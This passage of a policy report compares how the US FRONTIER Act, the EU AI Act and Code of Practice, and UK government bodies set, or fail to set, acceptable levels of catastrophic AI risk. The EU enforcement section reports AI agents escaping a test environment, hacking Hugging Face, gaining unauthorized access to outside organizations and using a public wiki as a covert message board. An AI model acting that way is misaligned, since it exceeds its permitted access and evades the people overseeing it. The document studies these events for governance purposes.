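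The bill counts deaths of "people" without limiting them to Americans, which suggests that foreigners' deaths count, but it doesn't specify how much weight they get. If an organization counted only the deaths of the roughly 340 million US residents, the $500 billion model could carry about a 1 in 9,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth, instead of 1 in 210,000. Some economists use lower values for preventing deaths in poorer countries, because people there can pay less to avoid risk. At an average of $1 million per death, $500 billion would offset 500,000 expected deaths, which is equivalent to a 50% chance of killing a million people. The bill doesn't forbid this calculation, though many people would find it repugnant.

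The method works least well for extinction. At $13 million each, 8 billion lives come to about $100 quadrillion, or roughly 900 years of the world's current economic output. Nobody could pay that sum. The $13 million measures what people give up to avoid a small risk to themselves in a world that carries on without them, and was never meant for valuing extinction. It also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born. If an organization included ten future people for every living person and valued them equally, the highest acceptable chance in the $500 billion example would fall from 1 in 210,000 to about 1 in 2.3 million. If it regarded extinction as infinitely bad, it could not accept any model with a chance of causing it. Economists who weigh growth against extinction often use people's future consumption instead, which can give very different answers.

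An organization might never reach these questions, because it weighs a risk only after deciding that the risk is "foreseeable and material". Suppose it thinks a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. That is 80,000 expected deaths, more than twice what $500 billion can outweigh, so the model should fail. But if the organization considered a 1 in 100,000 chance immaterial, it could leave the risk out, and the model might pass.

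### The case for balancing

Despite these problems, a balancing test has an advantage over a fixed limit because it counts a model's benefits, which can include lives saved. A model might speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 people but have a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million, which is an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. A fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 for such a disaster would block the model and, if the estimates are right, lead to 99,000 more deaths on average. The developer and the regulator can make this comparison without agreeing on the value of a life, since both sides of it are measured in deaths.

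The test also allows less risk from models that do little good. Benefits of $100 million outweigh fewer than eight expected deaths, so a model with benefits of that size would fail if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, which is ten expected deaths. A fixed limit would apply equally to this model and the medical model.

The test also doesn't always need precise estimates. If experts put the chance of an event killing a million people anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the $500 billion model passes at every estimate in that range. Regulators applying a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have to decide which experts to believe. This advantage disappears if the estimate of benefits is as uncertain as the estimate of risk, which may well be the case for a new kind of model.

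Finally, the bill's test is an acceptance criterion, which SB 53 and the White House's published policy both lack. A named person would have to sign an assessment of whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and critics could ask how they reached that conclusion. Most of the objections concern what the bill leaves out rather than the idea of weighing benefits. Congress could keep the test and, as British regulators do, combine it with a level of risk that no benefit can justify and a duty to keep reducing risk even when it is below that level.

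### A threshold that officials can only raise

The FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation the company used for training. Developers now appear to be building frontier models that fall below the legal threshold, a weakness Epoch AI had warned about.

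Both laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If Kaplan counts the same way, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside both laws. The company would probably still be a frontier developer, since training one model above the threshold is enough, but its duties under the bill apply to particular models. It wouldn't have to apply its safety framework to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and the Secretary of Commerce generally couldn't issue an emergency order against that model, however dangerous it was. (An exception covers models derived from one already under an order.) The president would have more freedom to act against such a model than against a larger one, because the ban on using other laws, such as export controls, applies only to models above the threshold.

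The bill makes this hard to correct. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years and may raise it but not lower it. The Under Secretary must also take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3 × 10^24 in two years, when the first review is due. The threshold would by then have to fall to a thirty-sixth of its original value to keep covering models of the same capability.

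Allowing only increases in the compute threshold can be justified on two grounds. More developers will cross any fixed threshold as chips become cheaper, and a company planning a small model might want assurance that officials won't extend the law to it. But the bill already protects small companies by applying most of its duties only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and the balancing test only to those that have spent $10 billion. For companies of that size, Congress could drop the compute threshold and apply the test to their most capable models, however much computation went into them.

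## The European Union: developers set the criterion and a regulator reviews it

The FRONTIER Act would have someone outside a company judge whether the risk from its models is acceptable. In the European Union, the company makes that judgment itself, but a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, already has the power to challenge it. The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can do so, and one step is for the developer to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

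### What the AI Act requires

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, the same two quantities that make up a risk threshold. It doesn't give a maximum for either.

The EU calls large-scale danger from general-purpose models "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has "a significant impact on the Union market" and can spread widely. The impact can come from the model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than California's, since it sets no minimum number of deaths and includes harm that kills nobody. It may also be narrower in one respect, because an attack on Brazil's power grid might not affect the Union market enough to count, although a pandemic would reach Europe wherever it began.

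The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that this threshold covered every frontier model at the time. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold as algorithms improve, whereas the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise its own.

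Developers of these models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't specify how far they must reduce a risk. A developer that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 would have mitigated the risk, and could argue that it had complied.

The Act comes closest to an acceptance criterion in its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Safeguards must leave such a system with a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable". The provision doesn't specify who judges, but in practice the company does, because it runs the risk management process. The same article requires companies to test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds", but companies choose these too, and the thresholds describe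 how well a system performs (such as how often it misreads a scan) rather than how much harm is tolerable.

Even this rule is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models.

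### How a developer decides under the Code

The Code of Practice explains what the duty to "assess and mitigate" means. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared, with a safety and security chapter relevant only to a few developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but can use other means to show that they comply.

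The chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its stated purpose is to ensure that systemic risks "are acceptable", and it sets out a series of decisions for a developer to make. An invented example with arbitrary numbers shows how these decisions fit together.

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. This falls under one of the four kinds of risk that every signatory must consider, and the others are cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

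Before the assessment, the developer has to "describe and justify" how it will determine whether a risk is acceptable. For the four listed kinds of risk, it must define measurable tiers "in terms of model capabilities", with at least one tier above those the model has reached. The developer in the example tests whether novices can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with the model's help. It decides that the model reaches a dangerous tier if 20% of them succeed, and that any model in this tier needs extra safeguards.

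The developer also has to "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The Code accepts estimates in words, so the developer does not have to produce the kind of figure that nuclear regulators use. The Code's examples are a score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a pair of numerical ranges, "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage", for which the developer supplies the values.

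The developer then sets a safety margin, which must be "appropriate" and allow for what the developer may have got wrong. Testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, the model may improve after the assessment, or users may get around the safeguards. In the example, the developer chooses a margin of five percentage points, so it treats any result of 15% or more as reaching the tier. In the test, 17% of the novices succeed, so the model has reached the tier, and the developer may proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The developer adds a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions and tests again. This time 8% succeed, so the developer decides that the risk is acceptable and releases the model.

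A second developer follows the same steps with an identical model, but sets its tier at 50%. With the same margin, it acts only when at least 45% of novices succeed, so it releases the model without a filter.

The difference in risk could be large. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a weapon, and that one in a thousand of those who master the procedure goes on to kill at least 10,000 people. The first developer allows a model without extra safeguards until the yearly risk reaches

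20 × 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000

while the second allows it until the risk reaches

20 × 0.45 × 0.001 = 0.009, or 9 in 1,000.

Both could describe the risk as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, and the Code requires neither to do this calculation. A developer must take its risk estimate into account when it decides, but may define the tiers by capability alone. The Code thus makes it optional to set a risk threshold first, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had recommended. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group that drafted the chapter, had co-written that paper.

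The Code does require the developer to justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. This is the most demanding part of the process, but it is slightly circular, because the only definition of acceptable risk is the one the developer supplies. The second developer might write that a 50% success rate is still below that of trained biologists. This offers some justification, and the Code has no figure that would show it to be inadequate.

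In other respects the Code is stricter than the laws in the United States. A developer must judge the "overall systemic risk" of the model as well as each risk separately, so a model that only just passes on biology, hacking and loss of control might still fail. The Code applies this test to each model separately and doesn't limit the combined risk from all models. If a model's risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer has to hold back, restrict or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the assessment. SB 53 doesn't require this. The Code also covers the development and use of a model inside the company, not only its release.

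The developer's framework has to include forecasts of when its models will reach the next tier, and these may be "probability distributions". A signatory may therefore have to estimate when a dangerous capability will arrive, but it never has to state what probability of catastrophe it would accept once the capability exists.

### What the AI Office can reject

The AI Office receives two main documents: the framework, which contains the tiers, and a report on each model, which gives "a detailed justification" for why its risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would fail. Officials could therefore compare the second developer's 50% with the first developer's 20%. The public might see neither figure, because the Code calls for published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

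The Code has no step at which officials approve either document. A developer has to finish its framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If it uses all the time allowed, officials have about a week to read a new framework before the model is on the market. They can object later, since signing the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a developer has complied with the Act. But they then have to use the Act's own powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out article by article:

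- The Commission can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model, or have someone else evaluate it, and require access for that purpose.
- It can order a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the rules or giving misleading answers, and Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is also grounds for a fine. The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

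The Commission can order safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern". This threshold, like the developers', does not specify a probability. Officials who objected to the 50% tier would have to explain why 9 in 1,000 is too much. If they cited the first developer's 3 in 1,000, they would be adopting a competitor's tolerance as the EU's. They would have to defend any other figure they used, possibly in court.

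They may be able to avoid the question. Before issuing an order, the Commission usually holds what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The developer in the example could agree to add a filter without either side naming an acceptable level of risk. This would be a sensible way to make one model safer, but the next developer would learn little from it about where the limit is.

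### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety questions concerned how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model,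 how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

By then the Commission had specific incidents to ask about. That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used an Austrian wiki as a message board. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to fix their own problems and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in public in connection with particular incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's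 Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

The investigation may depend on whether the Act applies to incidents that happen during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Constantin that this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the AI Office can enforce the rules on a model that helps a customer hack a hospital, but perhaps not on one that escapes and hacks the hospital during a test. This matters a great deal for catastrophic risk because a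 model that humans cannot control is dangerous even before it is sold. The Code's drafters seem to have understood this, because signatories promise to assess risk throughout development, but a voluntary promise may not extend what the Act covers. The Commission could reply that both companies already had models on the EU market and that the incidents show how they manage risk in general.

The Code also requires a signatory to reassess its framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risk from one of its models is not acceptable. The incident can involve a similar model from another company, so the Hugging Face attack arguably gave every signatory with comparable agents a reason to review its tiers for loss of control.

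In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk also summarizes, three civil society groups urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

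These are reasonable places for a regulator to start, because a developer whose agents escape their test environment has a security problem whatever its risk tolerance. But none of the questions reported so far is about what probability of catastrophe a developer considers acceptable, and the AI Office has not published a figure of its own.

### Speed in EU strategy

The Commission's strategy papers on AI are mostly about catching up with the United States and China. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aims to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The Apply AI Strategy, published that October, encourages companies to adopt an "AI first policy", which means considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve. It also advises them to weigh the risks, but does not specify how much risk is too much.

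The same concern about competitiveness also motivated the Digital Omnibus. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's economy had criticized its regulations, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the delay two months later.

Unlike the White House, the Commission mainly wants speed in adopting AI and is wary of speed at the frontier. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels is seeking a global agreement and has warned that fierce competition is pushing companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing. This position is easier to hold in Europe because most of the companies it would slow down are American. The position may also explain why the Omnibus postponed the rules that affect thousands of European businesses but kept the schedule for the few companies that build frontier models.

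### What developers write when the choice is theirs

Since the EU lets developers choose their criteria, its risk tolerance depends partly on what they choose. The frameworks they give the AI Office are confidential, but many companies have published a framework under the pledge they made in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve of these published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

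They scored each framework against 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance. On each criterion, 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% that it barely does, and 100% that it could hardly do better. Vague wording ("we may consider") scored lower than a firm commitment. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores.

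The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 51%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a rival already does.

Risk tolerance was different, because there was little to copy. No company reached 25% on defining one. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None described a process for setting a tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside or public views on it. The table shows how six of the companies described the harm they were concerned about:

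| Company | Overall score | Description of harm | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Help that "greatly increases" people's ability to cause catastrophic harm | A definition of "greatly", and a probability |
| OpenAI | 33% | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A probability |
| Meta | 21% | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | A probability |
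| Google DeepMind | 20% | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | Definitions of both terms, and any acceptance criterion for misaligned models |
| xAI | 16% | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse | A probability, and any tolerance for loss of control |
| Cohere | 8% | Ratings of likelihood and severity, from low to very high | A limit that combines the two |

SaferAI, the organization behind the study, based the scoring criteria on its own earlier proposal for managing AI risk, so a company with a different but sound approach could score poorly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could score well with capability thresholds set far too high, or poorly because it has not published its careful practices. These limits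 have little effect on the finding about probabilities, since a reader can check whether a framework contains one.

Companies were more willing to put numbers on capabilities than on risk. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is a good capability threshold because outsiders could in principle check it. But it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe would be at that speed, or why the figure should be a fifth rather than a half.

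Ziosi and colleagues write that organizations in other industries usually decide at the planning stage how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, then estimate the risk and compare the estimate with that criterion. They find that the emerging practices of AI developers often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it. One example is setting capability thresholds without basing them on a risk threshold. None of the twelve frameworks showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within a stated tolerance.

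Developers also disagree about which risk counts. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not cover a model that made an existing danger much worse. Anthropic and OpenAI had clauses that let them take account of competitors. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic reasoned that if another company released a dangerous model without safeguards, the additional risk from Anthropic's own model "would be small", and it might then relax its own requirements. All three companies considered marginal risk, but Meta measured it against what people could already do, and the other two against what competitors had done.

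Some companies have weakened their commitments. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published that August, left out the thresholds. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the study's assessment had closed, and the current version no longer includes the unilateral promise about absolute risk. But as a signatory of the Code, Anthropic has promised to proceed only if the risk from its model is acceptable.

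It could reconcile the two by defining "acceptable" as adding little to the risk that competitors already create. The Code's rule on acceptance criteria doesn't specify a baseline, so it doesn't clearly forbid this. If the AI Office accepts such a definition from one company, it will find it hard to refuse the others. Each company could then justify its own risk by citing the risk the others create, while the total rises.

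The AI Office can push standards up because signatories promise that their frameworks will be "state-of-the-art". When one developer adopts a better practice, officials can ask why the others haven't. This could improve governance a lot, since the best practices in the study added up to 75% and the median company scored 20%. It would do very little for risk tolerance until some developer writes down a probability. Instead of waiting for that, the AI Office could publish a level of risk that it would reject, but the Act doesn't oblige it to.

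## The United Kingdom: national risk assessment without a tolerance for AI

British regulators have published limits on tolerable risk since the 1980s, and in 2023 the British government founded an institute to test frontier models. The government has the experience and staff to set a risk tolerance for AI, but it hasn't published one. The UK has no law on frontier AI, and its AI strategy sets no limit on catastrophic risk.

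### How the National Risk Register scores risks

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal security assessment. It covers 95 risks and scenarios, including floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score them.

For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event after they exclude highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on its most severe consequences in seven areas, such as human welfare and the economy. They also score its likelihood from 1 to 5. For attacks they consider the next two years, because attackers change their methods quickly, and for everything else the next five. The last two columns of this table convert the bands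 into approximate yearly chances:

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, attacks | Yearly chance, other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 2,500 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 40 to 1 in 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 1 in 7 | Above 1 in 18 |

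A future pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so officials think its yearly chance is at least 1 in 100. That is at least fifty times the frequency at which the Health and Safety Executive would call an accident that kills 50 people at an industrial site intolerable. The government uses the score to decide how to prepare, for example by keeping stockpiles and emergency teams. The score doesn't imply that the risk is acceptable, because a pandemic isn't something the government can permit or refuse. An acceptance criterion, by contrast, is used to decide whether a company may do something it has chosen to do, such as release a model.

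The scores would also be a poor test of whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose frontier models raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack from 1 in a million to 1 in 2,000. The attack would be 500 times as likely, but its likelihood score would still be 1. The impact scale stops at 5, so an attack that killed 100,000 people would presumably score the same as one that killed everyone in the country. Excluding highly unlikely extremes makes sense for planning hospital capacity, but it would leave out much of the catastrophic risk from AI. Officials also focus mainly on harm within the UK, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which was written for an earlier edition.

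### AI as a chronic risk

Officials class AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, meaning a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. They don't score AI itself in the main register. They assess chronic risks by a separate method in the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, where AI is one of four entries under technology and cyber security. When departments update the main register, they must explain how chronic risks make sudden emergencies worse. For instance, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, according to the 2026 guide.

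This approach is reasonable for misuse, since AI mostly worsens dangers that the register already lists. But it works poorly for loss of control, because a system that escaped its developer might cause a disaster within days, and no existing hazard covers that. Defence Online (2026) reports that the latest edition added seven risks, including interference in democracy and failures of digital infrastructure. None of the seven involves an AI system evading human control.

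An MP had asked for such an entry in February 2026. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis pointed to a separate AI risk register, kept by the science department, that includes loss-of-control scenarios. When a minister was asked in 2024 how officials would decide what to record in that register, the minister listed factors such as models' capabilities, how companies release them, and how far existing safeguards reduce the risk. The answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives no level at which a risk would be too high.

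### Growth first, legislation later

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 proposed to regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology itself. It called for regulators to respond proportionately to risk and to "avoid stifling innovation or missing opportunities", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. This principle ties the response to the size of a risk but doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

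That October, days before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) addressed acceptable risk more directly. Its chapter on *Responsible capability scaling* lists seven practices for developers, one of which is to set "risk thresholds" in advance that "limit the level of acceptable risk". British officials were therefore using the concept months before the Seoul summit, but they asked companies to choose the thresholds and didn't propose any themselves.

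Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. According to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, ministers still intended in early 2025 to publish proposals that would build on the voluntary commitments made in Seoul and make the AI Safety Institute permanent.

By then the government's main strategy was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025. The plan is mostly about growth, though it also recommends continued support for the institute. In its official response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government promised researchers access to new supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge and welcomed more than £25 billion of private investment in data centers. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasize crime and national security. With this change,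 the government narrowed the list of harms the institute would study but did not say how much of each harm was acceptable.

The bill never appeared, and in January 2026 a speaker in a House of Lords debate complained that the government had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that nearly all AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When another MP asked in May where the bill was, the minister answered that the government had delivered 75% of the action plan and that AI was helping to revive productivity, according to Westminster Brief.

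By October, ministers were under more pressure, partly because AI agents had attacked government websites in other countries. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacked the data centers to build it and copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, cites a lawyer, John Buyers, who thinks this overstates the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by its owners, which is different from a ban. Even a real ban on building such systems in Britain would not cover models from the United States and China, which British people use and which could harm them.

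Narayan has also told a parliamentary committee that people too often see a trade-off between innovation and safety, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The claim is partly right, because people are slower to adopt technology they don't trust. But this view may help explain why the strategy contains no tolerance, because a government has to decide how much risk to accept only when making a model safer would mean giving something up, such as an earlier release.

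### What the AI Security Institute produces

According to Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the institute employs over a hundred technical experts. They test models for dangerous capabilities, try to get around safeguards, and advise developers on fixing what they find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

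In December 2025 it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. The report combines evaluations of more than 30 models since November 2023, according to techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ministers can use trends like these to see that a danger is growing, but they would still need to decide how much danger to accept.

The institute has also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might argue that its model adds little risk of a biological attack because novices who use it still fail at every difficult step of making a pathogen. Testers can check the evidence for each step, but deciding whether the model is safe enough also requires a standard for how much risk is acceptable. A British nuclear operator can compare its safety case with published levels of tolerable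 risk, but an AI developer has no such levels to use.

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so all this work depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By mid-October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

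### Who decides that a result is unacceptable

If the institute found that a new model let 40% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, up from 10% without it, someone would have to judge whether that was too many. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, that would trigger action. Such a level would be a capability threshold, which is less than a full risk tolerance.

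Narayan answered that the science department, which housed the testers, "does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities" where other departments are responsible for the risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage those risks between them, including "defining thresholds for harm". He didn't say whether any of the four had defined one.

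The same MP, or another on the same day, asked what the government could do to delay or ban the release of a model that the institute considered a serious weapons risk. In his answer, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces, Narayan cited laws for particular sectors but mentioned no power to block a release. One of these laws, the Procurement Act 2023, lets public bodies exclude risky suppliers. That could keep a dangerous model out of a hospital's computers, but it wouldn't stop a terrorist from subscribing to it.

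The main reason Britain has set no tolerance for AI risk is probably that no official has to make a decision that requires one. HSE's limits came out of an inquiry into whether to build a particular nuclear power station, and inspectors could act on them. Frontier models need no official approval in Britain. If ministers set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year and the institute then estimated a new model's risk at 1 in 1,000, ministers would have to admit that they couldn't stop the model. The institute's reliance on goodwill may also deter them from setting a limit, since a developer that expected to fail could withhold its model.

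Britain has a precedent for limiting a technology before it matures. In the House of Lords in January 2026, a speaker recalled Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility research, which proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days. At the time, according to Westminster Brief, they could keep embryos alive for only two days. The rule depended on an embryo's age and required no estimate of probability, so it resembles a capability threshold more than a risk tolerance.

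The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* makes senior leaders in other organizations responsible for "setting risk appetite and tolerance levels" when those organizations use AI.

### Parliament asks for a definition

Parliament's request became explicit in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, the first of which is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee, which has MPs from three parties, wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. It also noted that the institute is not a regulator, and listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap. Closing only one of these two gaps would achieve little. Without that power, any limit would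 be only advisory, and if the government had the power but set no limit, officials would have to decide case by case, as they do in the United States.

In the same report, the committee uses OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But there is no official figure for the risk that Britain would accept in return.

On November 29 the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read part of their letter to a committee of MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s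 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). These are serious warnings from the government's own experts, but "could" might mean a chance of 1% or 60%.

Burnham responded with the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Taken literally, this sets the tolerance for loss of control at zero, and the directors' letter suggests that no developer could show that the systems now in development meet it. But the Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), doesn't order or ask companies to stop building those systems, so the principle is better read as an aim than as a limit.

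Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public. Under the third, experts would check that developers are managing risks, so someone would again have to define when a risk is managed well enough. In October Narayan had left that decision to the companies, telling them not to release a system "if you cannot adequately control the risks".

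Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which could settle the question that Narayan's answer divided among four departments. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Those standards could include a level of acceptable risk, but if ministers followed the select committee's advice, they would have to choose that level themselves and defend it in Parliament.

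## China: graded risks and red lines

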